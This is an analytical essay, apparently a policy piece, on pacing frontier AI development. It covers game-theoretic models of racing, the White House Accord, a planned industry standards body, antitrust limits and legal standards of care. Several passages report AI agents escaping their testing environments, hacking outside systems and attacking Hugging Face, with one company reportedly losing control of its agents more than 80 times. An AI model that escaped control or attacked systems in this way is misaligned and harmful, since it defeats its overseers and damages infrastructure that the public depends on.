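In the basic model, each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. Real companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm can secretly race for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races in response.

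At intermediate risk, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the longest tolerable lag is about 5.6 years at a hazard of 0.08 but only about 8 months at 0.055. So secrecy matters most when risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the lag is too long, secrecy turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms would still prefer joint pacing but each gains by racing in secret.

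The remedy is to reveal progress before deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as one way to do this. An evaluator who could promptly announce that a company had sped up would shorten the lag much more than one who publishes only after months of redactions.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two firms. Pacing would be harder to sustain with more firms, because any one of them could push the frontier past the safety threshold. High effort was also harder to sustain in the larger groups in the laboratory experiments.

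The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard, whereas real executives disagree sharply about it. Suppose company A believes the hazard is 0.08 and company B believes it is 0.03. B expects a payoff of 7.69 if both race and 6.67 if both pace, so it races. A would prefer to pace, but if the two are tied, slowing down alone won't reduce the danger, because B's model becomes the frontier, so A races too. A standard can't fix this by changing what the companies expect of each other, because they disagree about the danger itself. Zuckerberg's and Huang's statements suggest that this disagreement is real, although both also have commercial reasons to play down the risk.

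The model also assumes that everyone can see the safety threshold and that it rises at a rate nobody controls. In practice, nobody knows exactly where it is, and researchers can raise it faster by working on safety. A faster rise could make pacing more practical than the example suggests. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04, and a hazard of 0.03 would move from the range where firms only race into the range where pacing is possible. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people could help raise the threshold faster if their work helps the whole industry, but probably not if it only secures Anthropic's own weights.

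### Whether anyone followed

OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence of a convention. The company had found faults in its own systems and would presumably have stopped to fix them whatever its rivals were doing. Its rivals also had little reason to treat the pauses as an invitation to stop too. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic paused nonessential training and froze some of its training environments, but that it did so because its own agents had escaped.

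Anthropic's November delay is a better test, because no incident forced it and the company wanted others to do the same. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone would. In the first few days there was no sign that a rival had delayed a training run in response. That is too soon to conclude much, since a company might need weeks to decide and might not announce its decision.

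Anthropic also delayed in a way that was hard for rivals to match. Amodei announced the decision at the end of November, when the delay was already under way, and did not offer to extend it if others joined. Rivals had no date by which to respond and no way to confirm from outside that training had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader's slowdown is worthwhile because the rival can see it and responds by pacing once it catches up. Anthropic could come closer to those conditions by announcing its next delay in advance and making part of it conditional on a matching delay that an evaluator can confirm.

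Both companies' policy proposals suggest that they don't expect voluntary restraint to spread far. Amodei wants legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for collective action among labs combined with "government interventions that shift incentives," and promises that concrete proposals for pacing will follow. If either company expected its rivals to follow an example, it would have less need to ask for their incentives to be changed. There would be clearer evidence of a convention if a company with no incident of its own postponed a training run and gave Anthropic's delay as a reason.

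### The case against pacing

Critics most often object that China would catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China had similarly changed their mind. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and the extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it.

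He proposes slowing China as well, by keeping export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That might help prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower is free to race until it catches up, so China's racing to catch up isn't in itself a reason for American companies to keep racing. But if those companies expect China to keep racing after it catches up, they have little reason to give up their lead.

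Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks safety needs many years, which the lead can't provide, so he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. A visible pause could change Chinese expectations, which a six-week delay to one training run probably can't do, but it is also much riskier if China doesn't respond.

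Another objection is that pacing protects whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race, and that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. He believes Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81 billion, whereas Altman had said in September that OpenAI would put off its own offering because it had too much safety work to do. The six-week delay counts somewhat against Karpf's charge, since it slows Anthropic but not its rivals. A waiting period imposed on everyone is more vulnerable to the charge, because equal delays tend to preserve the developers' current ranking.

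Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the sensible choice is to stop. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days, and he considers six generations optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the race to the top. Amodei admits that a company at the front accelerates the whole field, and Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices it would spread are still badly inadequate. Rivals might then match Anthropic's speed without showing as much restraint.

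## The White House Accord and the planned industry standards body

Anthropic announced its November delay alone, and no rival had promised to match it. By contrast, six companies signed a short joint statement on safety at the White House on September 29, 2026, and three of them are planning a body that would write common standards. The signatories already had their own safety policies or practices, but signing together could change what each expects of the others.

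### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in Paris. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

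The deadline seems to have had some effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and several other companies did so shortly before the Paris summit. But METR counted only 12 frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Only eight of the 12 included conditions for halting development, so at most eight of the 20 signatories had turned the strictest promise into a policy.

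*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They suggest that many companies kept the promise more in form than in substance, though they grade only the documents and don't show how carefully each company behaves.

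The Seoul text had no procedure for deciding whether a company had broken it. When Anthropic gave up its firm commitment to pause in February 2026, no one was responsible for deciding whether the new policy was compatible with what it had signed. Outside critics could still cite the joint promises, as they did when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

### What the six companies signed

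President Trump hosted the companies' leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed the accord, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

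Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's text. The core of the accord is "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't hack other systems | Which tests to run, and what result should stop a release |
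| **Internal checks** | Empower a team to verify that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent this team is of the people it checks |
| **Outside checks** | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls | Who qualifies, how much they can see, and whether they can publish |
| **Board oversight** | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors | Whether anyone outside the company learns what the reports contain |

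The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They committed to these steps whether or not they become law, though according to the text it "may make sense" to turn them into law eventually.

The White House accord sets no deadline or penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also promised to name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise."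 They add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

The accord makes each company responsible for its own technology and doesn't mention a slowdown. That is closer to Zuckerberg's view, that every lab can set its own pace, than to Amodei's. The participants disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

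### What signing together adds

A public signing lets each company's leader see the other signatures and know that the other leaders can see them too, which is about as close to common knowledge as companies are likely to get. If each company had instead sent Trump a private letter containing the same promise, none would have known that the others had promised anything, even if every company had meant it. If Trump had then told each of them separately, they would all have known about the promises, but none could have been sure that the others knew.

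The companies had already published most of their separate promises, so they could read one another's policies before they met at the White House. The signing added a common text and brought in Meta and xAI, whose willingness to accept outside checks had been less clear. If one of the six companies now has no outside evaluator, it can't easily argue that it never accepted the idea of outside evaluation.

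The vague wording limits how much this helps, because companies that all know the text still don't know what the others will do to satisfy it. In the earlier assurance game, company A adopts safeguards only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Suppose the payoffs for thorough audits are the same as they were for safeguards, and A is certain that B will hire an outside auditor, as it promised, but sees only a 60 percent chance that the audit will be thorough. A will then order a superficial audit. B may reason the same way, in which case both companies will order superficial audits and still have kept their word.

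Anthropic gives METR much more access than OpenAI gives Transluce, yet both arrangements plausibly satisfy the accord. A rival that knows only that a company complies therefore can't tell how much access that company's evaluator has.

The companies could use their regular meetings to make their commitments more specific, for example by agreeing on a minimum period of access or the right to publish a negative finding. This would add more than further general promises, because developers can plan around a joint text only as far as it is specific. The same limit applies to the Dumfries House Principles, another joint text, which followed in December 2026.

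### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a permanent organization to work out such details. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create a body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need world-class technical staff and a lot of computing power. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

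Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the plan stalled.

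The companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That report, from late September, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and so do the provisional name, the failed executive order and nearly everything known about the body's design. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives the most detailed list of its reported functions:

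- support outside safety testing before companies deploy a model;
- write rules for reporting incidents;
- turn the labs' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices;
- set qualifications for the people who audit models and labs.

The working group was also discussing whether the body should test models itself, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does now. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy until June, about becoming the body's chief executive.

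These functions would fill several gaps in the accord. For example, the accord requires an independent auditor but does not define one, and the Standards Authority would set the qualifications. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but it was still only a plan in early December.

### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private organization funded by its members. It has force because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can inspect its members' records, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm can't lawfully continue that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules, and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

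No law requires an AI developer to join the Standards Authority, and nobody has announced what powers it would have over its members. An expelled developer could keep training and selling models.

That matters most if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, a company got 5 by skipping safeguards alone and 4 if it and its rival both used them. Any penalty above 1 would therefore make using safeguards its best reply to a rival that uses them. FINRA can impose penalties that large. If losing the Standards Authority's approval were a penalty of only 0.5, the company would still get 4.5 by skipping safeguards. It could also resign before the body acted, which a broker can't do without leaving the business.

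Outside parties could supply some of the enforcement power that the Standards Authority would lack, as a government regulator did for the nuclear industry's inspection body. Large customers, insurers or government buyers could insist on models that meet the Authority's requirements, and California's disclosure rules would add some pressure to follow a widely accepted standard.

If developers are instead in an assurance game, the Standards Authority may need less enforcement power. It could help a great deal just by defining what counts as a thorough audit and publishing a list of the companies that pass one.

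### Objections to an industry body

Critics of the accord doubt that companies can police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself could reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Even a company with good internal controls can ignore what they reveal. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

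Trump answered that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them, which is similar to Hassabis's reason for wanting industry money. Both have a point about expertise, but companies can fund a regulator without being the only ones who control it. FINRA uses its industry's money and knowledge, and a federal agency still oversees it.

An industry body might still improve on current practice, in which each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates their access. If the Standards Authority assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund, a company couldn't easily replace a harsh one. Evaluators would also have less reason to fear losing future access over a critical report. It isn't clear from the reported plans whether the body would work this way.

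Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs had raised a similar concern in August, after the White House agreed on a voluntary framework with the largest companies and kept it private.

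Fixed costs make the complaint more serious. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, while a company with $50 million spends 10 percent. The usual reply is that expensive requirements should apply only to models with dangerous capabilities, which most small developers don't have. That works as long as the body measures capabilities reliably and doesn't lower the thresholds enough to cover ordinary models.

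Open-weight developers can't meet some standards. A company that serves a model through its own interface can monitor users and withdraw the model after an incident, but nobody can do either once people have downloaded the weights. A rule requiring such monitoring would amount to a ban on open weights. That may be right for a very dangerous model, since open weights increase exposure to misuse. But developers who rely mainly on closed models have a commercial interest in setting the danger threshold for such a rule too low, so open-weight developers need a say in setting it.

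Meta will probably be missing as well, at least at first. It isn't among the three companies behind the plan, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta signed the accord two weeks later, but the accord lets each company decide how to comply, and a standards body would take away some of that freedom.

Meta's absence would weaken some standards more than others. Three companies can benefit from a shared format for incident reports, or a shared way to run a cyber test, even if Meta doesn't join. A costly safeguard against misuse would work less well without Meta, because criminals could switch to a model that lacks it. Starting with three members could still be sensible, as Weber's work on slowly growing groups suggests, but a body without legal force can offer Meta few reasons to join later besides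 reputation.

### What antitrust law allows

Meetings between competitors to discuss how they run their businesses can be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, whatever the justification.

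A testing standard usually falls on the safer side of this division. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint evaluations, incident sharing and common technical standards among the useful forms of cooperation between labs. Companies that follow the same testing standard can still compete on price, quality and speed. A joint slowdown is riskier because it is meant to make every participant produce less or produce later. Felstead explains in a later article on pauses how the risk depends on their design.

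| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies agree on how to test models or report incidents | Moderate; courts would usually weigh the benefits and harms |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test can stop another's work |
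| Companies formally agree to pause together | Highest; a court might condemn the agreement automatically |

A court might not accept safety as a defense to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But the prospect of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general could deter companies from an agreement that a court would have allowed.

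The law therefore leaves developers most free to follow a convention that nobody has agreed to, like the one among Lewis's firms that follow a price leader. A developer can pause on its own, explain why, and hope that others do the same, but it has less reason to expect this than under any other arrangement. Commitments, notice, verification and penalties for defecting would all make a joint pause more dependable, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

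Companies can also break antitrust law by using standards to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld their liability. If the Standards Authority's founders wrote a rule mainly to keep out Cohere or open-weight developers, they could face a similar suit. The regular meetings under the accord also carry some risk. Discussing how to test for cyberattacks is probably safe, but discussing when each company plans to train its next model might not be.

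Companies and their critics disagree about whether Congress should change antitrust rules. Anthropic asked in 2024 for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbors, perhaps modeled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse." Felstead favors a narrow mechanism for cooperation on safety but opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

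The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because different activities need different amounts of legal protection. A testing standard probably doesn't need an antitrust exemption, though clearer guidance would help. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and those guidelines could make the rules clearer. A joint slowdown does need legal permission, and companies would be less able to abuse that permission if a public agency had to approve the terms and could end the arrangement.

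Courts have held that antitrust law doesn't apply to some securities industry rules because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises them. Without government oversight, the Standards Authority would give up both the power to punish its members and the chance of similar protection from antitrust law.

### The bills in Congress

A federal regulator could supply both. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which would build on recent and pending state laws. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would require of developers.

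- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. Industry standards could still matter a good deal under this bill.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

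A law that limited the pace of development would also remove most of the antitrust problem. As Felstead argues, companies that stop work because a statute requires it are not conspiring. The law would reassure a company that wanted to slow down but feared that its rivals wouldn't, since it would bind them too.

None of these proposals is law. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive," according to Duball.

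## Whether meeting a standard makes a system adequately safe

A developer that follows every rule its industry has agreed on could still end up in court after an accident, and the judge would have to decide whether following the rules was enough. The best-known American case on this question involved two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, they were towing coal barges north from Norfolk, Virginia, when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. The owners of the barges and cargoes sued. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers. The barges were unseaworthy too, so each tug was liable for only half the loss of its barge.

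A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tows sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in too if he had heard it. But the only radios on the two tugs were the masters' personal sets, which were out of order.

Few tug owners supplied radios, and Hand knew of only one line that did. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but thought a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages," and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

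The decision rests on narrower ground than those lines suggest. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, so there was no settled custom to overrule, and Hand could hold that the owners who used them were right "and the others too slack." A receiver was also cheap and fairly reliable, and the masters who took shelter had shown what they thought prudent before there was any lawsuit. If no tug had carried a radio and every tow had pressed on, the court would have had much less evidence to rely on. The same could happen with AI if every developer follows the same convention, because there would be no developer whose practice showed what more care would have achieved.

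A federal statute already covered radio transmitters, but Hand found it irrelevant because a transmitter is used to call for help, not to get news. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of care but not as a complete defense. Likewise, a developer that meets a standard on biological misuse couldn't expect that compliance to excuse a cyberattack by its model.

Hand later put his reasoning into algebra. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that an owner is negligent if

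B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the size of the reduction. Suppose extra monitoring costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It then saves 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million on average, so a company that skips it is negligent even if all its rivals skip it too. The difficulty is finding P. For a biological attack, as earlier, nobody has the data.

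On Hand's instrumental view, a standard is a tool for preventing harm, and a system that meets it may still be unsafe. On a constitutive view, meeting the accepted standard is what makes a system adequately safe, just as the rules of chess make a position checkmate. A mixed view is also possible, in which the facts determine how large a risk is and the standard determines how much risk is acceptable and what proof is enough.

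### When doctors set the standard

Courts have treated doctors much more leniently than tug owners. For most of the 20th century, an American doctor who followed the ordinary practice of competent doctors was not negligent, and a patient who sued usually needed another doctor to testify about what that practice was.

England had a similar rule from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and with very little physical restraint, and he suffered fractures. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

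This comes close to the constitutive view, because professional practice partly defines the care a doctor owes. But the treatment's risk of breaking bones didn't depend on what the profession thought of it.

Some courts have overruled a profession's own standard. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, which damaged her sight. The profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease, but the court reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless. At an assumed $5 a test, finding one case would cost about $125,000, which may well be worth paying to save someone's sight. But that figure excludes the cost of following up false alarms, which could greatly outnumber real cases of such a rare disease. Judges can also get a standard wrong,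 and the next year the state legislature passed a law that seemed intended to restore the profession's standard.

English courts have kept the *Bolam* rule but qualified it. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge may reject expert medical opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis.

Courts deferred to doctors partly because outsiders find medicine hard to judge, and partly because they expected doctors to put patients ahead of profit. AI developers can make the first argument, as Trump and Hassabis did in defending a large role for the industry, but they can hardly make the second. Medicine also has licensing, long training and treatments that doctors have tried on many patients, whereas the customs of AI developers are a few years old. AI developers seem closer to the tug owners, who saved money by not buying radios.

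Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, and its claims include negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI could offer industry practice as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

### What conformity means in the European Union

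European product law gives more weight to meeting a standard, at least at the start of a dispute. The AI Act does this through harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, meets the Act's requirements if it meets the standard. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If the standard covers accuracy but not the quality of training data, the developer has to show separately that its data are good enough.

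Authorities can rebut the presumption. The Act lists "shortcomings in the harmonised standards" as one possible reason they may find that a high-risk system breaks the rules. Under a separate article, they can require a provider to deal with a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even if the system complies with the Act. Member states can also object to the standard itself, and the Commission can withdraw the reference to it. So meeting the standard mainly shifts the burden of proof from the developer, who would otherwise have to show that its methods satisfy the law, to an authority, which has to show that they don't.

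Developers of general-purpose models can gain the same presumption by meeting a harmonised standard that covers their duties. Until one exists, the Act lets them use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Following the code doesn't give them the presumption, however, and according to the code itself, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, must show compliance by other adequate means.

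Signatories to the code also define for themselves much of what counts as an acceptable risk, and must justify their choice. The code therefore standardizes the procedure more than the result, so two companies could both follow it carefully and accept quite different chances of disaster.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. When someone has been harmed, a court takes into account whether the product followed safety rules, but compliance creates no presumption that the product was safe. The court must presume that the product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

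### California's measure of adequate safeguards

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public." That measure is based on what the public needs, without reference to what other labs do.

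To support the charge, the complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about how closely it watched its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

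These allegations depend on a safety standard to different degrees. To prove deception, California only has to compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, so a company that had promised less would be less exposed to this claim. The public nuisance claim is closer to Hand's approach. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that this claim rests on the danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public.

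*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, though a court could count violations differently. The state's request for an order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more. Attorney General Rob Bonta summed up the law as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place" in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). A judge who issued an order would have to decide what "proper" means, in effect writing a safety standard for one company.

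OpenAI answered that it had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This objection resembles the tug owner's defense, and Hand's reasoning implies that a failing isn't acceptable just because it is common.

OpenAI may still have a better argument than the tug owner had, because a working radio was easy to buy, while no lab yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its instructions. The argument is weaker for the testing environment than for the models' behavior, since better isolation and quicker responses to warnings don't require solving alignment.

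In another November lawsuit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and know of no reliable way to control their systems. If that is right, a developer that copied the best practice of all its rivals would still fall short of adequate safety. But a developer without a reliable safeguard can delay building or testing the model, just as the tugs without radios could have waited at the Breakwater.

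### Rules that create what they govern

Some rules create the things they govern, and part of a safety standard may work that way. This constitutive view sounds odd for barges, since no rule can keep a leaking one afloat. But under a simple threshold, close to the one Anterola and colleagues proposed, a model that completes a simulated attack on a company network even once is "high-risk," and its developer must add safeguards before releasing it.

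John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), contrasted rules that summarize experience with rules that define a practice. Someone may set aside a summary rule when it clearly doesn't fit the case. The rules of baseball define a practice, so a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood the game. There may be good reasons to change the rules, but those are for whoever writes the rules to consider, not a player at bat.

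If the threshold only summarizes experience, a developer that feels sure its model is harmless may release it without the safeguards, but if the threshold defines a practice, the developer has to add them now and argue for a different threshold at the next revision. Treating the threshold as a practice is better for coordination, because rivals can't predict a company that reopens the question with every model. However, a threshold can be badly wrong about which models are dangerous, whereas the rules of baseball can't be wrong about what a strikeout is because they define it. Developers also help write their own rules, so Rawls's separation between making rules and following them is hard to keep up.

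John Searle's formula for a constitutive rule is "X counts as Y in context C." A piece of paper counts as a $20 bill because people accept it as one, and a model that completes the attack counts as high-risk because the standard defines it that way. Searle called these institutional facts and contrasted them with brute facts, which don't depend on anyone's acceptance. Developers could agree to change which models count as high-risk, but that wouldn't change what a model can do to a hospital's computers. The constitutive view fails if it treats that ability as depending on acceptance too.

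Andrei Marmor argues that some conventions constitute a practice instead of solving a problem that existed before it. Such a practice has its own ideas of what counts as doing well, as chess has the idea of an elegant win. Safety testing may be developing these ideas too. Specialists admire a clever evaluation or a candid system card, and new researchers learn what good work is partly from what specialists admire. If a threshold became part of that practice, applying it skillfully would be a mark of good work, which would encourage care that no written rule could compel. But people can become very good at a practice that no longer serves its original purpose well, and that purpose is what people outside the field care about.

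John Finnis comes closest to the mixed view. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he takes up Thomas Aquinas's idea that reason often settles only the outline of a law, and someone with authority has to fill in the rest. Aquinas compared the lawmaker to a builder who must give the general idea of a house a particular shape. A doorway one meter high is too low, but nothing makes 2.1 meters right and 2.2 meters wrong. Once the builder has chosen a height, the carpenter should make a door that fits.

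"Don't release a model that is too dangerous" is likewise a real requirement, but it is too vague for developers to follow together. It might be reasonable to require safeguards once a model succeeds in one of 10 trials, or in one of 20, and choosing one of these thresholds gives everybody a reason to use it. But choosing a plainly reckless threshold would not make it reasonable. Finnis also assumes that whoever chooses has authority to act for the common good. A few competing companies have a much weaker claim to decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

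Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2015), argue that constitutive rules are regulative rules in another form. Suppose two groups of herders avoid fighting because each grazes only its own side of a river. They could call the northern land one group's property and add that owners may graze their property. Or they could drop the word "property" and just state who grazes where, without changing how anyone behaves.

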